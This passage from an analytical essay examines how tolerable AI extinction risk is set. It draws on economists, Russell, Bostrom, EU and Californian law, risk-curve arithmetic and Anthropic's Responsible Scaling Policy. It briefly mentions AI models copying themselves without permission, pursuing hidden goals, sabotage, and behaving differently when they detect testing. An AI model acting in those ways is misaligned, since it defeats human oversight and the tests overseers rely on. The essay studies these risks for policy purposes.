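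Jones also tried giving more weight to the distant future. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since people would be risking an enormous future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too. Caring about the long term therefore doesn't settle whether the limit should be higher or lower.

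None of the figures in the table depends on how dangerous AI is. Jones calculates them from the benefits of AI and from what people value, and somebody then has to compare them with the actual danger. He gives two reasons his limits may be too loose. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but many people think extinction is worse. The models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

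Other economists' assumptions give much stricter results. In one calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction grows over time but always seems almost negligible. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, particularly if the planner is patient and AI would bring fast growth.

### From one in a billion to 97%

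Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compares the acceptable risk of extinction with that of a nuclear meltdown in Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. If the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

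Judging from those multiples, he seems to put the present risk between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year. At the upper figure, the risk over a decade would be about 10%, within the range that the heads of AI companies have given for the total risk.

His choice to make the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for meltdowns is a judgement. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, and a limit reduced in proportion would be one in ten trillion a year. On the other hand, even a limit of one in 100 million a year works out at an average of about 80 deaths a year across the world's population, a tiny toll by the standards of most industries. Nothing about AI determines where the limit should fall between these two approaches.

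Russell hasn't always given the same figure. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that the acceptable level of extinction risk would presumably be zero. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a public session dated the same day, reports that he suggested one in 100 million a year. A limit of zero would be a very different rule, because no developer could ever show that a powerful system carried no risk at all.

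Russell wants companies to prove safety before release, as aircraft makers and builders do, with a separate tolerance for each kind of harm. An AI that impersonates a human once a month might be acceptable. Companies answer that they don't know how to comply with any numerical limit, and Russell replies that this argument wouldn't be well received if it were made about nuclear power stations. But he accepts that nobody can calculate the risks of large AI models properly without understanding how the models work. He therefore also proposes "red lines", forbidden kinds of behaviour such as an AI copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

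The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought many people to the subject, compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person alive now has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect to live longer by launching it when

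(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful superintelligence adds only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of one in three. The calculation also assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety improves, waiting is often best, though usually for a few years at most. He tends to favour fast progress to the point where a superintelligence is possible, then a pause of months or a few years before its full release. People usually become more cautious in versions where they care less about the distant future or get less out of each extra year of life, although caring less about the future can make them hurry if life after the launch would be much better.

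Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. He notes that also counting the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out can justify even very long delays. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the people whose interests Bostrom counts.

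Russell's strictest figure above zero and Bostrom's loosest differ by a factor of almost a billion, before adjusting for one being yearly and the other not. Even if Russell and Bostrom agreed that a given system had, say, a 5% chance of killing everyone, Russell would forbid it, while launching it would be the better choice under Bostrom's simple model. They disagree about what to compare the risk with and about who counts.

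Bostrom and Jones also find that the right limit differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has more to gain from the gamble and less to lose than someone who is young and comfortable. But nobody can take the gamble alone. If one country launches a superintelligence that kills everyone, the dead will include people who would have set the limit at one in a billion as well as people who would have set it at 97%.

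### Limits in current law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing a number. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a loss of control over AI or help with making weapons. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and companies may show that they comply in other ways.

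A company that signs the Code promises to write down criteria for deciding which systemic risks are acceptable, judge its own model by them, and decide whether to go on developing, selling or using it. The criteria are typically tiers that the company defines mainly by what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The Code gives no figure for the acceptable probability of a catastrophe. Each company therefore sets its own limit, although the duty to have one comes from the EU.

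The companies' discretion is limited because they have to justify their criteria. The signatories also accept that they will often need safety measures at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. The required precautions can therefore become stricter without any vote, as researchers invent better ones. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order recalls were to follow a year later.

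Russell told Handelsblatt that a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The EU's approach has trouble meeting that test because the companies propose what counts as acceptable. A company can follow its own criteria perfectly and still be wrong about whether a model in a low capability tier is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because that depends on the model itself.

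California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do less to limit what companies may build. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, groups them with an Illinois law, SB 315, as transparency legislation, which he says aims to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. A developer breaks this kind of law by failing to disclose something, and companies still decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable.

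Amodei explains that Anthropic supported these laws because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks".

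He does not give a number for "unacceptable", so somebody would still have to set the level. But his reason for changing the law is factual. New evidence about AI made him want a stricter rule, and he expects that later evidence may justify an even stricter one.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California had come close to a stronger law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, aimed to stop large AI systems from killing many people or causing cyberattacks that cost more than $500 million. It would have made developers liable for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that those models did not pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

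AI companies and investors fought the bill. Anthropic proposed changes, and when the bill came through the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in August, Wiener accepted many of them. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quotes him as saying he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

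The best-known amendment to SB 1047 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the bill's website, begins its explanation with how hard it is to foresee what a model will do. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes reasonable care as a well-established standard in common law, the law judges make through their decisions. Under the bill, reasonable care would depend partly on whether a developer followed safety standards from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

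Reasonable assurance concerns how confident a developer can be in its model, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. A company could run every recognised test, follow all the official guidance and still be unable to tell whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. It would arguably have taken reasonable care, but would find it much harder to claim that it could give reasonable assurance. No court ever had to decide how much the two phrases differed, so the size of the change remains a matter of opinion.

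Other amendments changed who would enforce the limit and how. They removed the California Attorney General's power to sue a developer for negligence before a catastrophe had happened, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that the Attorney General could still seek a court order against a company, and could sue if its AI caused a catastrophe. The amendments also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its work to an existing state agency. Developers who lied to the authorities would face civil rather than criminal penalties. People who adapted someone else's open model would have no duties under the bill unless they did a large amount of further training.

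Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, although Wiener hadn't taken all its suggestions. But SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quotes Martin Casado, of the investment firm a16z, who called the amendments "window dressing". Another critic asked of the new standard, "Who evaluates this?" The question was fair, because the limit depended on the word "reasonable", and somebody has to decide what is reasonable in each case.

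The amendments to SB 1047 changed what developers owed, how the state could punish them and who would check, but they didn't change the AI systems themselves. A model that would have helped someone attack a power grid on 14 August would still have done so on 16 August, whichever phrase the bill contained. If testers had found that week that a model could design a new virus, people would have learned something about the danger, but the bill's wording would have stayed the same until legislators voted to change it.

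A legal limit works by changing how people act. It can affect which systems companies build later and how carefully they build them, and a badly chosen limit can do harm of its own.

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15. The Senate passed it by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The veto meant that developers no longer faced the prospect of either standard, but it did not change how dangerous any model in California was.

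## Whether nature fixes a threshold, and how much proof is enough

A lorry's chance of getting under the low bridge drops sharply once it is taller than four metres, the height of the beam. Driving speed has no such threshold, because the risk of death rises a little with each extra mile an hour. Survival therefore doesn't require any particular speed limit, and setting one at 70 miles an hour means choosing how many deaths to accept.

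On the factual reading of an alignment standard, "survival requires S" singles out one S only if the conditional risk drops sharply at some level of alignment, as with the beam. If the risk falls smoothly, many such statements can be true. Perhaps any system below level 3 carries a risk of at least 20%, and any system below level 5 a risk of at least 5%. Both statements fit the formula for the factual reading, with h at 20% in one and 5% in the other. But somebody has to choose a tolerable risk, and so a value of h, before either level becomes "the requirement".

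### Steep and shallow curves

One formula, the S-shaped logistic curve, can describe both cases:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − x0)))

Here x is the quality of a system's alignment on some scale, x0 is the quality at which the risk is 50%, and k sets how steeply the risk falls. Real risk may not follow this curve, but the curve makes the arithmetic easy. The risk reaches 1% when e^(k(x − x0)) is 99. Since ln 99 is about 4.6, getting from 50% to 1% takes about 4.6/k units of alignment quality. The table gives the distance from x0 to several limits, including Bostrom's 97% and Russell's one in a billion. Russell meant his figure as a yearly risk, but it is treated here as a single risk.

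| Tolerable risk | Distance from x0 if k = 10 | Distance from x0 if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | −0.35 | −3.5 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 1.4 | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 2.1 | 20.7 |

Suppose the systems that people could build score between 0 and 100, with x0 at 50. If k is 10, Bostrom's limit allows everything above 49.7 and Russell's allows everything above 52.1, so the two limits differ only for systems within a range of 2.4 points. An engineer who reports that survival requires a score of about 52 and a legislator who bans anything below 52 arrive at nearly the same threshold, so it hardly matters whether they treat the standard as a fact or a rule.

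If k is 1, the strip is 24 points wide, about a quarter of the scale. If k is 0.1, Bostrom's limit allows any score above 15, while Russell's forbids every system, because even a score of 100 leaves a risk of 0.7%. On a curve like that, which systems are allowed depends almost entirely on the choice of limit. The word "required" can hide this, as *The Alignment Trap* (2025) shows. The paper assumes that the chance of catastrophe rises continuously with alignment error, and that society tolerates a smaller chance of an accident the more people it could kill. It then derives the "required" precision from that tolerance. In an invented example, a society that accepts a one in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, and scales its tolerance in proportion, would accept a one in 80 billion chance of eight billion deaths. A society that tolerated more risk would require less precision.

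Commercial flying is a real example of a shallow curve, because there was no single year in which it became survivable. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Barak puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights and says deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. For a small risk on the logistic curve, a hundredfold fall takes 4.6/k units of x, so with x in years, k was about 0.09.

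The value of k depends on the scale, so marking the same systems out of 1,000 instead of 100 cuts k to a tenth without changing the danger. The steepness of the curve should therefore be judged by comparing the width of the drop in risk with the differences between systems that people might build, and with the error in their measurements. A steep curve makes it easy to agree on a limit but hard to apply it. If k is 10, a system one point above x0 has a risk of one in 22,000, while a system one point below it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A test that is accurate to within one point can't tell these two apart.

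People may also not know where the threshold is. Suppose the risk falls from 100% to zero at a single alignment score, and a planner thinks every score between 0 and 100 is equally likely to be the one. The planner's estimate of the risk then falls by one percentage point for each point of alignment. The planner still has to choose how much risk to run, just as if nature had fixed no threshold.

### From 0.0% to 0.0%

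In MIRI's dialogue, Amber tells Coral that raising the drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral replies that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, on which extra effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds of failure against success at 1,000,000 to 1. A few tactful tips to Mr. Topaz might make success five times as likely and bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

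The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%, and Coral thinks a project like that is worth the effort. Reaching Amber's 10% would require more than seven fivefold improvements. Coral adds that if Mr. Topaz hears of a competitor and rushes, his chance could drop by a factor of ten, again from 0.0% to 0.0%. A tenfold drop in the odds would leave the 15% project with a chance below 2%.

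Yudkowsky made up these odds for a character, and they don't show that there is a sharp threshold. Every logistic curve looks flat at its ends when the vertical axis is in percentages, whatever the value of k. The odds do help explain his remark that most of the work is in getting the risk below near certainty, and that getting it under 5% would take only slightly more effort. Starting from a million to one against survival, reaching even odds takes 13.8/k units and going on to a 5% risk takes another 2.9/k, which is less than a fifth of the total for any k. But going from 5% to one in a million takes a further 10.9/k, which is not a slight increase.

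Soares's comparison with a probabilistic circuit does have a sharp threshold, fixed by mathematics at exactly 50% accuracy. If a circuit gives the right answer 51% of the time, engineers can run it about 13,500 times and take the majority answer, which will be right 99% of the time. If the circuit is right 49% of the time, the majority answer will be right only 1% of the time.

Majority voting works only if errors in different runs are independent. A circuit that always fails on the same problems will fail on them in all 13,500 runs. We also can't take a majority vote over AIs that might kill everyone, and without the voting, the analogy gives no reason to expect a threshold at 50% or anywhere else.

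### How fragile are human values?

The traditional argument for a steep curve is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that gets them slightly wrong would create a worthless world. In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace explained why she wasn't convinced that this made the problem "world-destroyingly hard".

Her first doubt is about the usual examples, in which somebody writes down human values, forgets boredom or consciousness, and gets a universe that is endlessly repetitive or has nobody in it to enjoy it. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine that learns from many faces makes different mistakes, and its imperfect faces still look like faces. She thinks values learned the same way might be slightly off without leaving out anything vital.

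Her second doubt is about speed. If an AI takes over suddenly, its flaws may last forever. If AI gradually becomes a large part of the world's systems, people can go on correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already push back against many badly aligned things, such as companies and political contests. Grace thinks these are empirical questions about the size of different effects, and she hadn't seen much analysis of them.

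A commenter replied that any AI that maximised its own model of human morality would find and exploit the model's errors. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues proved theorems that make this worry precise in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their set-up, researchers train an AI until its values agree with human values closely enough to pass a test, then let it reshape the world.

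One of their examples is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People most want both trains to go straight, which they value at 0.9. They give 0.7 to only one train turning, 0.4 to only the other turning, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1. It is right about three of the four outcomes, but with enough power to get what it wants, it will crash the trains. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, and an AI could be right about all but one of them and still prefer the worst.

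Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make catastrophe possible. In a world that varies continuously, a test that tolerates even slight disagreement cannot rule out a catastrophic AI, because the AI's values could match human values nearly everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst outcome. Even an AI that cares about everything people care about can go wrong if it trades those things off differently. For example, a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

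If AIs usually turned out like this, the curve would drop sharply at the slightest departure from perfection. The theorems prove only that such AIs are possible. Cross and colleagues say their spike isn't a natural shape for values, and that working out the probability of such AIs would require knowing which values training tends to produce. Grace's face and their spike are opposite guesses about those values, since a learned face is slightly wrong everywhere while the spike is extremely wrong in one place.

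The harm also depends on how hard the AI optimises. One formula in the paper makes the probability of each outcome proportional to e^(power × the AI's value for it). For the railway AI, starting with four equally likely outcomes, the chance of a crash is 25% at zero power, 31% at a power of 1, 70% at 10 and 99% at 50. The AI's values are the same throughout, so the level of alignment that survival requires must depend on the system's power. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose an action from among the best few per cent instead of always taking the best. Carlsmith likewise worries less about flawed goals in AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. The curve could be steep for one kind of system and shallow for another.

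The shape of the curve also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theorists often compare an AI with the best possible one, although an AI can fall short of the best and still do good. Their scale starts from how things would go with no AI. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than that, but hardly causes a catastrophe. At the other end of the scale is a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, and they measure how far the AI moves things towards it by undoing what people have built up. The scale is continuous, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether an outcome was a catastrophe has to choose a cutoff.

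### A threshold in the world as a whole

Barak argues that the damage an unaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, so he thinks people are looking for the threshold in the wrong place. With its more than 50 nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak expects humanity to survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned AIs have far more computing power than unaligned ones.

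One commenter objected that superintelligence might bring a century of new technology in five years, and that the defenders would have to survive every lethal invention. If they had a 95% chance of surviving each of ten inventions, they would survive all ten only about 60% of the time. Barak answered that he was claiming only that people should be able to hold off unaligned AIs that are completely outmatched, not guaranteeing a good outcome.

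Another commenter pointed out that the most powerful AI could copy itself until it ran on most of the world's computers, and the copies would share its flaws. This affects whether there is a threshold. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of being unaligned. If those chances are independent, about 5% of a large population will be unaligned, and the other 95% can police them. If the chance is high enough, the defenders start to lose, so there is a fairly sharp threshold, as there is with majority voting. If all the AIs are copies of one design, there is a 5% chance that all of them are unaligned and a 95% chance that none are. The risk is then the chance that the design is bad, so halving that chance halves the risk, and there is no threshold that must be met to survive.

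### Does accepting a fact involve a value judgement?

Even if there is a sharp threshold, researchers have to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on values. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

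Rudner wanted to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they accepted that an atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question. Compton's figure of three in a million is the kind of answer he sought.

Anyone deciding whether to accept "survival requires S" can make two mistakes. If they accept it and it is false, they may delay or give up an AI that would have saved lives. If they reject it and it is true, they may help kill everyone. If the second mistake is 1,000 times worse, they minimize expected loss by acting as though the claim were true whenever its probability is above about 0.1%. That may be sensible, but it is odd to call it "accepting" the claim, because they would think the claim was almost certainly false.

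Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and let other people make the decisions. He gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children and a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys need different levels of confidence in the same batch. If a scientist declares the batch "accepted" or "rejected", the verdict will be wrong for one of them, whereas each could weigh a reported probability against what is at stake.

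Jeffrey's method suits the claim "survival requires S" rather well. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that building a superintelligence without S carries a 90% risk of catastrophe. If the researcher simply rejects the claim as unlikely, a government might conclude that it can ignore S. If the researcher reports the probabilities instead, the government can calculate that the risk of building without S is at least 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, which is 30,000 times Compton's limit. A risk that high is an excellent reason to meet S even if the claim is probably false.

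Somebody still has to turn the probability into a decision. Jeffrey compares betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold with actually skating on it. You can adjust the size of a bet to match your confidence, but if you skate and the ice breaks, you can't limit the loss in the same way. Building a superintelligence is more like skating. The value judgement passes from the researcher to whoever decides to build it, or whoever has the power to stop them.

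Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, so the value judgement comes back in. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also noticed that electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

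For AI, the problem is mostly practical, because published estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ greatly and there is no agreed method for choosing among them. Researchers can avoid some false precision by reporting a range, such as 1% to 50%. But a regulator may not know how to act on a very wide range, and narrowing it means deciding which errors to risk.

### Rat livers and safety tests

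Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. She uses the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists run this risk when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, long before they have a probability to report. People who later use the probability usually don't see those choices, so they can't correct for them as Jeffrey would like.

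Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical's toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists who later examined the same slides of liver tissue counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, at the paper industry's request, seven pathologists went through the slides again. They couldn't agree on the borderline cases, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a "consensus" in the published account. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the recount. Pathologists risk exposing the public to a poison if they call every borderline case harmless, and imposing needless costs on industry if they call every one cancer.

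Regulators also disagreed about whether dioxin had a threshold. Toxicologists usually assume that every poison is harmless below some dose. Research on radiation suggests that cancer is different, because a single particle can start a tumour and a smaller dose only makes this less likely. In the Dow study, rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, which looked like a threshold, but each group had only 50 rats, too few to reveal an increase of one percentage point. However, nearly all the tumours at the higher doses were in livers that the dioxin had already badly damaged. If the damage caused the tumours, a threshold was plausible. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

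AI testers face the same difficulty. If a model tries to escape its controls in 1% of test runs, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will include no attempts. Testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about three million if the rate is one in a million. So when a more carefully trained model passes every test, its developers may have aligned it well enough to end the danger, or they may have run too few tests to detect the remaining danger. Even a very large number of runs won't help if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

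Douglas argues that testers who can't rule out either explanation should consider which error would be worse. Wrongly assuming a safe level may let a catastrophe through, while wrongly denying one may block a useful system. Following Hempel, she holds that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence to demand but can't count as evidence themselves, so her argument doesn't let anyone believe whatever they like. Neither the expense of a delay nor the severity of a possible disaster is evidence of whether an AI is safe.

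Testers could still make their choices visible by publishing the number of runs, the rule for classifying borderline behaviour and the cases they found hard. A regulator who worries more about missed warnings than false alarms could then count the borderline cases as failures and see whether the model still passes.

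## Telling the two readings apart when a standard mixes them

When testers publish their rule for counting borderline cases, a regulator can distinguish what they measured from what they chose. People who write alignment standards rarely make this distinction clear, and often put a claim about survival and a limit they chose into the same sentence, sometimes into the same word.

"Required" may be the worst of these words. "Oxygen is required for a bonfire" and "A permit is required for a bonfire" have the same grammar, but only the permit is required by somebody, and the passive voice lets the speaker leave that person out.

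"Must" similarly leaves something unsaid. In 1977 the linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that listeners complete it with an unspoken phrase beginning "in view of". A park keeper who says the fire must go out by ten may mean in view of the by-laws, or in view of how little wood is left. Someone who says an AI must be aligned before anyone builds it may mean in view of the law, or in view of what the AI would otherwise do.

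"Safe" is ambiguous too, as Lowrance's definition showed. A company could keep a promise of safe AI by improving the AI or by deciding to accept more danger.

Someone can reasonably mean both at once. A legislator who believes that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone will probably want a law against building one, and may use the same sentence to state both. Confusion arises when someone argues against the belief with reasons that bear only on the law, as Amber did when she asked Coral to relent. Four questions help to tell the two readings apart.

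### Four questions for a mixed standard

One way to tell the two readings apart is to ask who could change the standard. If a board or a parliament can alter it by voting, at least part of it is a rule. In 2011 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the temperature it recommends for cooking whole cuts of pork from 160°F to 145°F. The department could change the recommendation because it had chosen that number, but it could not change how quickly heat kills bacteria.

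One way to tell which reading fits part of a standard is to ask what would show that part to be mistaken. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally required stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of skill at copying themselves and operating alone. In 2024 the company concluded that models at that level didn't need those safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was correcting a belief about danger, which evidence could support or undermine. The policy also used to commit the company to a full round of tests every three months. No experiment could refute that commitment, although people could argue that it was wasteful or lax.

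The consequences of breaking a rule depend on who notices and what they decide to do, but the harm from missing a physical requirement doesn't depend on anyone noticing. Anthropic once finished a required round of model tests three days late. It disclosed this in 2024, judged that the delay had posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months so that its staff wouldn't rush. But if thieves are able to copy a dangerous model, they can do so even if the company has passed every audit. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and the reviewers look at procedures, not outcomes. A clean report therefore shows that the company did what it had promised, but not whether that was enough.

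One way to tell the two readings apart is to see how a requirement changes when a competitor ignores it. People often relax a rule they have set for themselves when their rivals don't follow it. A factual requirement can change too, but it usually becomes stricter. Anthropic writes that the security a developer needs depends on the strongest likely thieves outside any credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as thieves. If one of them leaves, the others need better security, just when they are most tempted to spend less on it.

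### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Like the frameworks that other companies later adopted, it tied precautions to capabilities, and Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still used that phrase.

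That promise combines a question of fact, a choice and a rule. The question of fact is whether a set of safeguards keeps the risk below, say, 1%. The choice is which risks are acceptable, and the promise contains no number. The rule is to hold back a model that fails the condition, and it binds only its author.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, took the promise to imply that Anthropic would pause if it believed the risks were unacceptably high, as did many other people. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's third version, concedes in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Its own board could loosen the commitment, whereas Odysseus's sailors had orders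 to tie him tighter if he begged to be let go.

The early versions also had clauses about competitors, which Williams and Freund quote. Under version 1, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help with the defence. Under a much wider clause in version 2, from 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were conditional in principle.

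Version 1's exception is compatible with the factual reading, because an AI that helps to stop a catastrophe might lower the total risk even with loose safeguards. Version 2's exception is harder to reconcile with it, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's own model less dangerous. It changes what Anthropic would achieve by being careful, which is a reason to change a rule.

Before Anthropic dropped the promise, it had trouble telling whether the promise's conditions had been met. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long trial in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway.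 Williams and Freund, however, describe an incentive for the company not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The same difficulty arose with AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but added that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, including the threshold and the requirement to explain. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though it was not required to.

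### "What it would take"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has a table of dangerous capabilities. For each capability, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. Another lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic introduces as "what it would take, at an industry-wide level," to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because it fears that pausing while others carry on could make the world less safe. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the split.

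The industry-wide column is the closest any company has come to writing down the factual reading next to the policy reading. Anthropic expects to revise it as people learn more about AI, the way one would revise a claim that might be wrong. But the column isn't purely factual, because "reliably low" implies a tolerable level of risk without giving a number, and someone who accepted a 10% risk would need fewer entries. The entries also state what developers "should" do, so they are technical norms in von Wright's sense, which rest on a claim about necessary conditions.

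The company column is a set of rules, and the policy includes the procedure for changing them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version with a list of changes. It has also promised to try not to weaken its public safety goals merely because it can't achieve them.

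Williams and Freund point out that version 3 reverses the old competitor clause. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. The commitments depend on who has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
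|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
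| A competitor is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most for safety because it covers a race between companies that don't trust each other. Anthropic keeps the right to pause in that case, and in April 2026 it added a sentence to make that clear.

One part of version 3 limits the confusion between danger and competition. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports. If it decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to the risk other companies already create, it must acknowledge any significant risk its models pose in absolute terms. The board and the trust must also approve the report. The company can relax its rule, but not by pretending that the system has become safer. Its own staff still write the report, and outsiders have to review it only in certain cases.

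### The AI research threshold

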